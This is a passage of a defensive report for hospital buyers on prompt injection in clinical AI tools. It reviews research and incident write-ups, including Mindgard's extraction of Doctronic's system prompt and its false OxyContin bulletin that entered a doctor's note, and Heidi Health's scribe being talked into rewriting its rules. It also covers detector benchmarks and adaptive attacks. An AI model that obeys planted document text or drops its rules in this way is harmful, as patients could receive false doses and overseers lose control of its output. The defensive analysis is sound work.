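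Faint writing is more worrying than clear writing because a radiologist would probably notice large print across a liver. Faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% with clear writing to 14% with faint writing, perhaps because the model could not read it. The researchers also tested two defenses, a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor and an added instruction to behave ethically. Neither defense helped three of the models, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ethical instruction cut successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%.

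The study used 18 images, too few to estimate how often the attack would work on a given type of scan. Every image showed a cancer, so the study did not test whether planted text could make a model report one that isn't there. But the attack requires no access to the hospital's or vendor's systems. Anyone who prepares the disc or upload that a patient brings from another clinic could add the text.

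### Separating obedience from harm

An injection can work without hurting anyone. For example, if the referral assistant follows text in a letter and opens its summary with the cardiology clinic's new telephone number, the patient is no worse off. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), a different team from the one that tested thalidomide, set out in *MPIB* to measure harm separately from whether an injection works. The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (MPIB) is a public collection of 9,697 test items built from existing medical questions.

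Most of the benchmark's items (8,471) contain no attack and test whether a model still answers ordinary and ambiguous questions. Another 644 put the attacker's instruction in the user's question, and 582 put it in a document supplied with the question, such as a false guideline update. Because those 582 items always include the poisoned document, the benchmark measures what a model does after reading one, but not how often a search would find it.

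A judge, itself a language model, scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of attacked items that score 2 or more. Its Clinical Harm Event Rate (CHER) is the share that score 3 or more:

CHER = answers scored 3 or 4 ÷ all attacked items with a valid score

Lee, Jang and Choi present the success rate as a measure of compliance, but both rates use the same harm scale and differ only by the share of answers that score exactly 2. An answer that followed a planted instruction as harmless as the telephone number would score 0 and count in neither rate. A hospital that wants to know how often a product follows planted instructions has to count those cases separately.

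The following results are for five of the models with no added defence.

| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: CHER | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: CHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
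| MMed-Llama 3 8B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Under indirect injection, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had the same attack success rate, but Llama's answers were seriously harmful more than twenty times as often. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss this difference. Medical training gave no obvious protection, since the medical models had some of the worst results.

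The paper's introduction claims that indirect injection causes several times more serious harm than direct injection in high-risk categories, but its main results show the reverse for every model. The type of question may explain part of the gap, because the team built the direct items from medical exam questions and the indirect ones from questions about research papers.

The samples are also small. The percentages fit a test set of about 67 direct and 64 indirect items. On Qwen 2.5 72B, telling the model to rank its system instructions above any document reduced the CHER for indirect injection from 7.8% to 1.6%, which at that sample size is a drop from five answers to one. The same instruction raised the success rate of indirect attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 57.8% to 75%. A vendor's evidence that a defence works therefore needs to come from tests on the model the hospital will use.

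The judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, which was also one of the models under test. In two sets of 150 answers labelled by human experts, it caught 75% and 91% of the severe cases. It may also score Qwen models too leniently, and two of them had the lowest indirect CHER. The benchmark tested only models that anyone can download, mostly from 2023 to 2025, so its rates do not carry over to the commercial models in many hospital products, although the distinction between a successful attack and a harmful one still applies.

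### Planting text in the patient's record

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) covers single models and groups of models that discuss a case before answering. The attacker has roughly the same access as someone who writes to the referral inbox, and can add text to the patient's record but cannot change the question or see the models' messages to each other. The researchers count an attack as successful only if the system answered correctly without it and then switched to the answer the attacker wanted, so the system's ordinary mistakes are not counted.

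*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examines the internal activity of medical models during injection experiments. Its method extracts this activity and puts it into words, so that a monitor can check more than the model's answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model is unlikely to have.

Both the benchmark and *The Model Knows Better* start with the text already in place. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on the security of healthcare agents, suggests that it could get there through conventional attacks on data, including SQL injection. An intruder who can alter a database field may not need to send the referral assistant a letter, because the text could be placed in chart notes that look like the hospital's own work.

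A record can also mislead a model without containing any instruction. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health claims. Some prompts were real discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. This is misinformation rather than injection, because the note contains no instruction to depart from the model's task. A nurse who reads the summary would be misled either way, so a hospital should ask about both.

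Studies of health disinformation are easy to confuse with this work. Modi (2026) tried to get six consumer chatbots to write false health content. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models* covers the case where the person who sets up the chatbot wants it to produce falsehoods. Neither study involves an honest user whose document contains planted text, so neither bears on the referral inbox.

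For the referral assistant, the attackers in these experiments correspond to quite different people.

| Experiment | Where the attacker's text entered | Who could do this to the referral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The user's message, on its way to the model | Someone who controls the nurse's browser or software between it and the model |
| Yang and colleagues | The application's own prompt | The vendor's staff, or an intruder in the vendor's systems |
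| Clusmann and colleagues | An image or its accompanying text | Another hospital, an imaging centre, or a patient who uploads a scan |
| Lee, Jang and Choi, indirect items | A document supplied with the question | Anyone who can fax, email or upload a document |
| *The Model Knows Better* | The patient's record | Anyone whose text reaches the chart |

### Doctronic and the false dosing bulletin

Two cases from early 2026 involve working products rather than bare models. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a public medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. It also supplies the AI for a pilot in Utah that renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. The security company Mindgard tested the public chatbot on 9 January 2026 and published its account, *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, on 3 March. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits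 from alarming results.

The testers had only an ordinary user's access. They began by telling the chatbot that the conversation had not yet started and that their messages did not come from a user. It then output its system prompt, despite a rule against revealing it. The testers obtained about sixty pages of instructions, including separate prompts for eight medical specialties.

The chatbot also disclosed that its knowledge ended in June 2024. The testers pointed out the gap and gave it a bulletin from a regulator they had invented. The bulletin raised the standard starting dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, to 30 milligrams every 12 hours. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that this is triple the typical level for most adults. Posing as a man with chronic back pain, the testers then asked only for the standard dose, and the chatbot recommended the bulletin's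 false dose.

Next they asked to see a doctor. Before such appointments, the chatbot writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical summary, which the software sends to the physician. The plan in this note included the tripled dose as if it were the system's own recommendation, and nothing in the note showed that the patient had supplied the guideline behind it.

The false dose remained after the conversation ended because Doctronic's software stored the note and added it, as medical history, to the system prompt of the same user's later chats. Mindgard found the dose there without repeating the attack. A user could therefore delete the original chat and start a new one in which the false dose looked like established history. The referral assistant's saved summaries pose the same risk.

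Other false bulletins led the chatbot to repeat a vaccine conspiracy theory and to give instructions for making methamphetamine. Mindgard did not assess whether the instructions were accurate. The SOAP note matters more to a hospital than these outputs because it carried the text from a patient's chat into a document written for a doctor.

Mindgard's record of the disclosure runs as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
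|---|---|
| 9 January | Mindgard tests the chatbot and finds the weaknesses |
| 23 January | Mindgard asks how to report them, a Doctronic employee replies, and Mindgard sends a PDF with the details, which the employee passes to an internal team |
| 25 January | An automated message closes the support request |
| 27 January | Mindgard replies that the problem remains and that it will publish |
| 29 January | Another automated message closes the request |
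| 3 March | Mindgard publishes |

Doctronic's main answer was that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah version looks up medicines in the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It works from a list of 190 drugs, cannot change a dose, and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Other software checks doses against outside clinical databases, and unusual behaviour is referred to a physician. Pavelle said a researcher might get the chatbot to claim it would change a prescription, but the prescription itself would not change. Utah's Office of AI Policy took a similar view and said it had known about such risks before the pilot began.

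These limits are the right kind of response because they operate outside the model. But Doctronic described the design to MedCity News without providing results from an attack on it. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The physicians who oversee the pilot are Doctronic employees, so their review is not independent evidence either.

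Pavelle also said the experiment was confined to a single session. That is hard to reconcile with Mindgard's account of the stored note, though he was right that the attack did not change the system for other users. He told Axios that elsewhere in the country a licensed physician reviews prescriptions before they are authorised, and that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances.

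Mindgard made a good case that a user could get a false dose into a note meant for a physician, and into that user's later chats. It did not show that a physician would act on the note, and it requested no prescriptions. Its tests provide no direct evidence about the Utah pilot. Doctronic and Utah gave plausible reasons why the attack would fail there, but those reasons don't address the flaw in how the public product writes notes. Similarly, a hospital would lack direct evidence about a product if the tests it was shown were run on a different version.

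### Heidi Health and the scribe that diagnosed

Emergency departments across New Zealand use Heidi, an Australian ambient scribe, and about 1,250 clinicians and other front-line staff have access to it. Its system prompt forbids it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* outlines how testers got round that rule on 3 February 2026 by typing a short series of requests. They got the scribe to reveal its instructions, write a new set that permitted what the old ones prohibited, and recite the new set as its own.

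The AI scribe Heidi at first declined to diagnose an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, fatigue, indigestion and breathlessness on the stairs. After the manipulation, it diagnosed her, explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity, and gave advice on poisons and bombs.

The attacker in this case is the clinician using the tool. In *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, by Kate Green of RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, says a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the result. He calls this a known property of language models and says Mindgard's post overclaims. Sonny Taite, Health New Zealand's director of digital innovation and AI, called it a minor issue contained within an isolated test session. He said it had put no patient information at risk and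 had not connected to Health New Zealand's systems.

The session log Mindgard printed supports them on that point, since it lists no recordings, notes or documents. Mindgard's stronger argument is about tired clinicians who want a quick diagnosis. They can already ask a general chatbot, but a scribe has the patient's details and the hospital's approval, which may make its answer seem more trustworthy. Mindgard also argues that a scribe that can diagnose may count as a medical device. Green cites Australian media reports that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing Heidi.

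The disclosure went better than Doctronic's. On 19 February Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. Mindgard sent them on 23 February. Heidi answered that its new safeguards already blocked the attack and provided a test system, and on 1 March Mindgard confirmed that the original attack no longer worked. Welsh says Heidi had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard made contact. The dates are consistent with this, since more than two weeks passed between the test and the first message.

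Mindgard notes that New Zealand's expert advisory group reviewed the product for eight to ten months without addressing these weaknesses. However, Mindgard typed its attack and did not report testing whether a patient or relative could change the note by speaking an instruction during a consultation. A hospital buying a scribe should worry most about this spoken form of injection.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

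None of these studies or cases includes a confirmed injury to a patient, or an attack by anyone other than researchers and testers. The AI Incident Database lists Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), but the article describes the thalidomide simulation, not an event in a clinic. It also reports that more than 94% of tested interactions produced unsafe responses, but that rate covers only the attacked conversations. With the controls included, the rate was 106 of 216, or about half. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks to health systems, likewise explains injection with an invented example, in which someone asks a poorly secured system for a list of patients with HIV.

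The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. If hidden instructions in a letter made the referral assistant leave out an allergy, the omission would look like an ordinary model error. Staff would either correct the chart or fail to notice, and either way they would have little reason to search the letter for hidden text.

These experiments did not measure how often a clinician would catch the error. Lee and colleagues list the absence of clinician oversight as a limitation, and Mindgard stopped before any physician acted on the false dose. The results also cover only what a model writes, so they do not show whether planted text can trigger an agent's actions in the EHR.

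For a buyer, the largest gap in the published evidence is the lack of results for the complete path through a hospital product, from the incoming fax to the nurse's review. Most published success rates cover only what happens after the attacker's text has arrived and before anyone has reviewed the answer. Any step on the full path could stop an injection, and some could make it worse, for example by turning print too faint for the nurse to see into plain text for the model.

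## What input validation stops and what it misses

A vendor can first try to stop an injection in the software between the fax line and the model. The checks made there are called input validation, and they range from a limit on file size to a second AI model that looks for planted instructions. A vendor that writes "all inputs are validated" may mean any of these checks, and they stop very different things.

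### File type, size and schema checks

The simplest checks examine a file without interpreting what it says. When an outside practice uploads a referral, the software can confirm that a file named as a PDF really is one, is under a size limit and contains no program code. If the referral has structured fields, the software can check them against a schema, a set of rules for what each field may hold. A date of birth must be a real date in the past, and the urgency must be "routine", "soon" or "urgent".

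These checks take few resources and give the same result every time. They block many malicious programs and damaged files, and they keep a paragraph of text out of a field meant for a date. Replacing a free-text box with a fixed list makes a hospital a little safer, although a sender can still pick "urgent" for a routine case. The letter itself has to remain free text, and Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection.

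### Why a letter cannot be validated like a date

A few lines of code can separate valid dates from all other input, and text that passes can only name a day. Nobody can write such a rule for harmful letters, because no finite description covers every harmful meaning. An attacker can reword a request endlessly, translate it or spread it over two paragraphs. David C warns against blocking "known bad" content for this reason.

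No list of blocked wordings, however long, would be enough, because the harm depends on the patient. "No known drug allergies" is true of many patients but could kill one who is allergic to penicillin. The sentence contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it too. Software could reject the statement when it is false only if it already had accurate information about the patient's allergies.

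OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also reports that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks on the company's products, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In its example, a plausible work email about a restructuring led ChatGPT to look up an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. The attack worked in half of the tests.

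### Hidden text, metadata and invisible characters

A nurse who opens a letter sees the page, but software that extracts the text may take everything in the file, which can include white text on a white background, comments, deleted passages that the word processor kept, and metadata such as the title and author. The vendor can strip all of this out. Or the software can turn each page into an image and read the text from that, so that the model receives roughly what the nurse could see.

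Invisible characters need separate treatment. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some with no visible shape. Most have legitimate uses, such as controlling the direction of writing, but an attacker can also use them to spell out a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether five leading models follow instructions hidden this way. It encodes the instructions in two ways, one using zero-width characters and the other using a block called Unicode Tags, which a security researcher had earlier used to smuggle instructions into Microsoft Copilot.

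*enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, describes a typical cleaning function. It replaces control characters and deletes zero-width characters and those that reverse text direction. It also marks any line that begins with a role label, such as "system:", as quoted content, and neutralises symbols that could close a quoted block early. *enclawed* does not claim to offer a complete defence. None of these steps covers Unicode Tags, so a message written in them would pass through the function as described.

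Keeping only the characters that the hospital's languages require is safer than deleting known bad ones. Choosing them still takes some care, since Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters that *enclawed* deletes.

Hidden text is also a useful warning sign, because few honest senders hide instructions in a letter. But many scanners add an invisible layer of text behind the image in a PDF to make the document searchable, so an alarm for any hidden text would go off constantly. An attacker can also put words in that layer that differ from those in the image. The software can catch this by reading the text from the image again and comparing it with the hidden layer.

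Cleaning does nothing about an instruction in ordinary black print. The cardiology clinic's request about its telephone number would pass every check so far.

### Scans, images and speech

A fax reaches the hospital as an image, so a text filter has to run after optical character recognition (OCR) has converted the image to text. If a vendor's filter checks only uploaded text, it will miss every fax.

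Some models read images without a separate text stage. The vendor can run OCR on a copy and filter the result, but the OCR program may not read the same words as the model. In the cancer-image experiments by Clusmann and colleagues, faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on two of the four models, and an OCR program that expects black print could miss the faint writing. *What the model knows but does not say* reuses 19 images from that work and looks for the injection at a later stage, comparing how often the medical model's answer and its internal state each reveal the planted text.

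Speech has the same timing problem, since a filter can only examine the transcript. An ambient scribe also receives genuine commands. A doctor may tell it to leave a remark out of the note, and a relative could say the same words. The filter can't tell them apart from the transcript unless the software also reliably records who was speaking.

### Phrase matching

A phrase matcher compares the text with a list of suspicious wordings, usually written as search patterns that allow for small variations. The basic version of the tool in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has 26 pattern-based detectors. Such a filter is fast, and anyone can inspect its rules. It catches an attacker who copies a well-known phrase from the internet but misses one who paraphrases it.

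In a hospital, a phrase matcher also raises false alarms, because ordinary notes are full of commands. A discharge letter to a family doctor may contain "stop warfarin", a correction may contain "disregard the previous dose", and a radiologist may tell colleagues to ignore an earlier report because it belonged to another patient. Each of these overrides an earlier instruction, which is the pattern the filter is designed to catch. Unlike an attacker, though, the sender has the authority to give the order, and the reader is supposed to follow it. A hospital that blocked such messages would lose some of its most urgent safety warnings.

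Trained models can learn not to flag harmless prompts just because they contain suspicious words, though not all of them do. NotInject is a public set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a model that screens prompts, wrongly flagged 1.77% of those with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other models flagged none. The prompts are not clinical notes, and a discharge letter with a long list of medicine changes could easily contain more than three such words.

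### Injection detectors

An injection detector can be a trained classifier, like Microsoft's in the EchoLeak case, or a second language model. The developer trains a classifier on many examples of clean and attacked text to score new text between 0 and 1. The software flags everything above a threshold, often 0.5. The catch rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

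*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on three public benchmarks. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers about computer code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, and the detector has to check the text each tool returns, such as a calendar entry or a product record. To make the comparison fair, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the clean inputs in that benchmark. The table shows five of the detectors, with their false alarms at the default threshold in the second column.

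| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged by default | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

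PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and almost useless on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which gave it training on the same kind of document. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding document was unfamiliar. Liu's checks found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on text similar to what agents read, and it performed best on both simulations.

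A vendor's score on emails or web pages is therefore weak evidence about referral letters, which none of the three benchmarks contains. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too. In one false alarm, PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." its maximum score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. A hospital can measure its own false alarm rate by running a few thousand old letters through the detector, which requires no examples of attacks.

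Several of the detectors, used as their documentation describes, process only the first 512 tokens, roughly a page, so they would miss an instruction on page three. Splitting long text into pieces and checking each one, as Prompt Guard's documentation recommends, solves that problem but gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

Long documents can also cause false alarms in a detector that reads them in full. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false-alarm rates on long texts for three detectors, including DataSentinel. *WAInjectBench* (2025) used segments of web pages, emails and messages, and rated DataSentinel among the best, with consistently few false alarms. Text length probably explains much of the disagreement.

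*WAInjectBench* also found that detectors rely heavily on explicit instructions to identify attacks and miss those without them. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), LLM Guard's detector caught none of the attacks in a deliberately difficult set when the researchers held false alarms to 1%.

Liu's study has limits. It has a single author, its agents are simulated, and it leaves out the closed commercial detectors that a vendor might well use. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu treats the catch rates as upper bounds because an attacker who knows the detector would get more attacks past it.

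### Detectors on medical text

*The Model Knows Better* tested several of these defences on 591 medical exam questions with planted text. Two of its eight attacks instruct the model to give a wrong answer, while the other six try to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study. The results below come from a system in which several copies of a model can discuss a case.

| Defence | Attack success with Qwen | Attack success with Llama |
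|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |

All three helped, and on questions without planted text the system's accuracy stayed the same or changed by about a point. But exam questions are short and tidy, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms on real discharge letters.

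The remaining successes came mostly from persuasion. One note attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists. It succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the existing defence that worked best against it. PromptArmor flagged none of the texts in MPIB, the medical benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi. They had warned that clinically phrased injections resemble legitimate recommendations.

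*The Model Knows Better* proposes checking the medical claims in a record instead of searching for injections. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction. If any judgement supports the system's answer, a larger model checks every judgement in the record against the findings. The software then deletes the judgements that fail and reruns the question.

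This reduced attack success to between 4% and 7%, at a cost of about $2 per 1,000 records. At that price the referral assistant's 200,000 documents would cost $400 a year, but the actual cost would be higher because letters are longer than exam questions. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for referrals. First, it deletes true judgements that the model cannot confirm. On the hardest questions, a true and helpful note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the method lowered it to 52%. A specialist's letter is valuable because it contains conclusions that other readers could not reach alone. Second, the method accepts every finding as true, so a false laboratory value or allergy statement would pass.

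### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 20 of the referral assistant's 200,000 documents a year are malicious. The vendor's detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, which sounds excellent. It catches 19 of the 20. But 1% of the other 199,980 documents is about 2,000 false alarms, so the share of alerts that are real is

19 ÷ (19 + 2,000) = 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in a hundred points to an attack, because attacks are so rare here that even a small error rate on clean documents produces far more alerts than the attacks do. If only 2 documents a year were malicious, about one alert in a thousand would be real.

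Raising the threshold improves this share but lets more attacks through. The rates in the next table are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught, of 20 | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 20 (rounded) | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| As sold | 95% | 1% | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 200 | 7% |
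| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Published detectors often have a worse tradeoff between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *PromptShield* (2025) found that an early version of PromptGuard, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. At the hospital's volume, it would catch four or five attacks a year and raise 6,000 false alarms.

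*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a Llama model as the judge and changed only the wording of the question it was asked. The wording with the lowest catch rate caught 11% of indirect injections, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The wording with the highest caught 93%, with a false alarm rate of 18.9%. At the hospital, the first would catch about 2 attacks and raise about 2,800 false alarms, while the second would catch about 19 and raise nearly 38,000. The second wording also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection.

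Vendors may also quote a false-alarm rate for parts of a document rather than the whole. If the software splits each letter into ten pieces and the detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces, independently of one another, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of clean letters. The hospital would then have about 19,000 false alarms a year instead of the 2,000 it expected. Liu found the same effect in agents that call several tools. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs, which interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

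Whether 2,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged document. If the software rejects it, 2,000 genuine referrals a year go missing or arrive late, which may well do more harm than the 19 attacks would have. If a nurse reads the original letter, the hospital has about eight letters to check each working day. At five minutes each, this takes around 40 minutes, far less than the 27 hours needed to check every summary. The nurse's attention may still wander, because nearly all the alerts will be false.

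### Marking the text as untrusted

Spotlighting changes the document to help the model distinguish it more easily from the model's instructions, but does not check whether the document is malicious. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with a system prompt instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

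- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character, so the marks run all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code, such as base64, that a capable model can read but that looks nothing like the instructions.

A Microsoft team tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding brought it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tests.

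These results are impressive, but the attack was very simple and the models date from 2023. Hines and colleagues recommend against delimiters because more effective versions are also easy to implement. They separately warn that an attacker who learns the marker can insert a copy of it. Microsoft now uses randomised markers. GPT-3.5 made mistakes when decoding text, so the researchers advise using encoding only with the strongest models. Hospitals should be especially cautious about encoding, since one wrong digit could change a dose.

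Google researchers tested marking by inserting markers into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the attack, which changed how the model divided them into tokens. The researchers expect the defence to work poorly in some languages. If their explanation is right, the markers may do less than intended to show the model where text came from.

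On medical text, *The Model Knows Better* found almost no benefit from delimiters. Attack success rose slightly on four of the five systems tested and fell by about three percentage points on the other. This makes sense for attacks that persuade, because the model is supposed to use the facts in a referral letter, and marking them as data does not make a false one less convincing. Spotlighting raises no false alarms, but it also does not alert the hospital to an attack.

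### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that somebody wrote before the test began. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied what happens when the attacker can respond to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it tested 12 published defences with four kinds of adaptive attack:

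- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text bring the desired output closer.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it when they make progress.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts over and over.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

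The researchers chose whichever methods suited each defence. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and two, marked below, target jailbreaks.

| Approach | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the document; RPO (jailbreaks) | Above 95% success for each, against rates as low as 1% when fixed attacks faced Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching |
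| Training the model | StruQ; MetaSecAlign; Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 96% for MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2% on fixed attacks; 100% for the others |
| Detectors | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor; PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard; above 90% for the others |
| Secret checks that the attacker supposedly cannot predict | Data Sentinel; MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

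People were even more effective than the programs. On a selected set of tasks, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The competitors also found 123 injections that worked against the detectors at their strictest setting. Many successful injections looked like routine office policy, and the researchers argue that a detector could not flag them without also flagging much more harmless text.

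These percentages do not predict how often an attack on a hospital would succeed. The researchers gave the attacker generous computing power and repeated attempts because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search attack also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who faxes a letter to the referral assistant sees neither the score nor the draft summary.

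But the attacker may not need the hospital's feedback. Anyone can download many of the detectors that Liu tested and practise against them before sending a letter, so a vendor that relies on one of these is less protected than the attacker's lack of feedback suggests. The study is therefore strong evidence against claims that a filter stops injection, and against near-zero attack success rates measured only with fixed attacks.

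### What filters are still good for

Supporters of filters usually argue that they stop simple attacks, make other attacks harder and produce warnings. Nasr and colleagues agree in part, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Microsoft says that its own detector, Prompt Shields, only lowers the odds that an injection will succeed, and it designs its products on the assumption that some will get through.

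Input validation can stop most low-effort attacks if the detector suits the documents. In Liu's tests, Horizon-Labs caught most of the fixed attacks in the agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. A hospital is likely to face copied attacks as well as clever ones, so filtering out the copied ones is worthwhile. But a filter can't stop a plain false statement, such as one that a patient has no allergies. This may be the easiest attack, because it takes no technical skill.

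It is harder to estimate how much work a detector adds for an attacker. An attacker who gets no feedback from a private detector could need many letters to beat it, but might learn to beat a public one with an evening's practice. More detectors help against fixed attacks, and *WAInjectBench* found that a combination caught more than any single detector, with slightly more false alarms. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks also got through combinations, so a vendor should not multiply the miss rates of three filters as if they failed independently.

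The most neglected benefit of input validation is its warnings, and a pattern of alerts can be more informative than any single one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a practice that sends 200 letters a year should trigger about two false alarms a year. Five alerts from that practice in one week would justify a telephone call, even if the cause turned out to be a new letter template. An attacker who has to practise on the live system may produce a similar cluster. To notice it, the hospital needs each alert to record the sender, and it needs a named person to review the alerts.

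For the referral assistant, a flagged letter should go to a nurse who reads the original before any summary appears. The detector then only sorts letters, so a false alarm delays a referral by minutes instead of blocking it. Letters that pass the filter need protection too, because carefully prepared attacks are the most likely to get through.

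## Limiting the damage when an injection succeeds

Some letters containing injected instructions will get past any filter, and the model will follow some of those instructions. The harm then depends on the controls the vendor has built around the model. Most of these work however the attack is worded, and many are easier to check than a filter. An engineer can find out for certain whether the referral assistant's account has permission to send email, whereas a detector's catch rate is only an estimate.

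### Training the model to rank its instructions

The least certain of these controls is inside the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model application to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine, which real operating systems reserve for a trusted core. The paper proposes training models to follow the instruction from the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. The system prompt outranks the user, and both outrank text that a tool returns, such as a letter. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. It reports that the earlier work used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them.

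This training only helps if the software labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything under a privileged label, whoever wrote it. If the vendor's software pastes a referral letter into the nurse's message, the model will give the letter as much weight as the nurse's own words. A hospital can check which role the letter appears under in the complete prompt.

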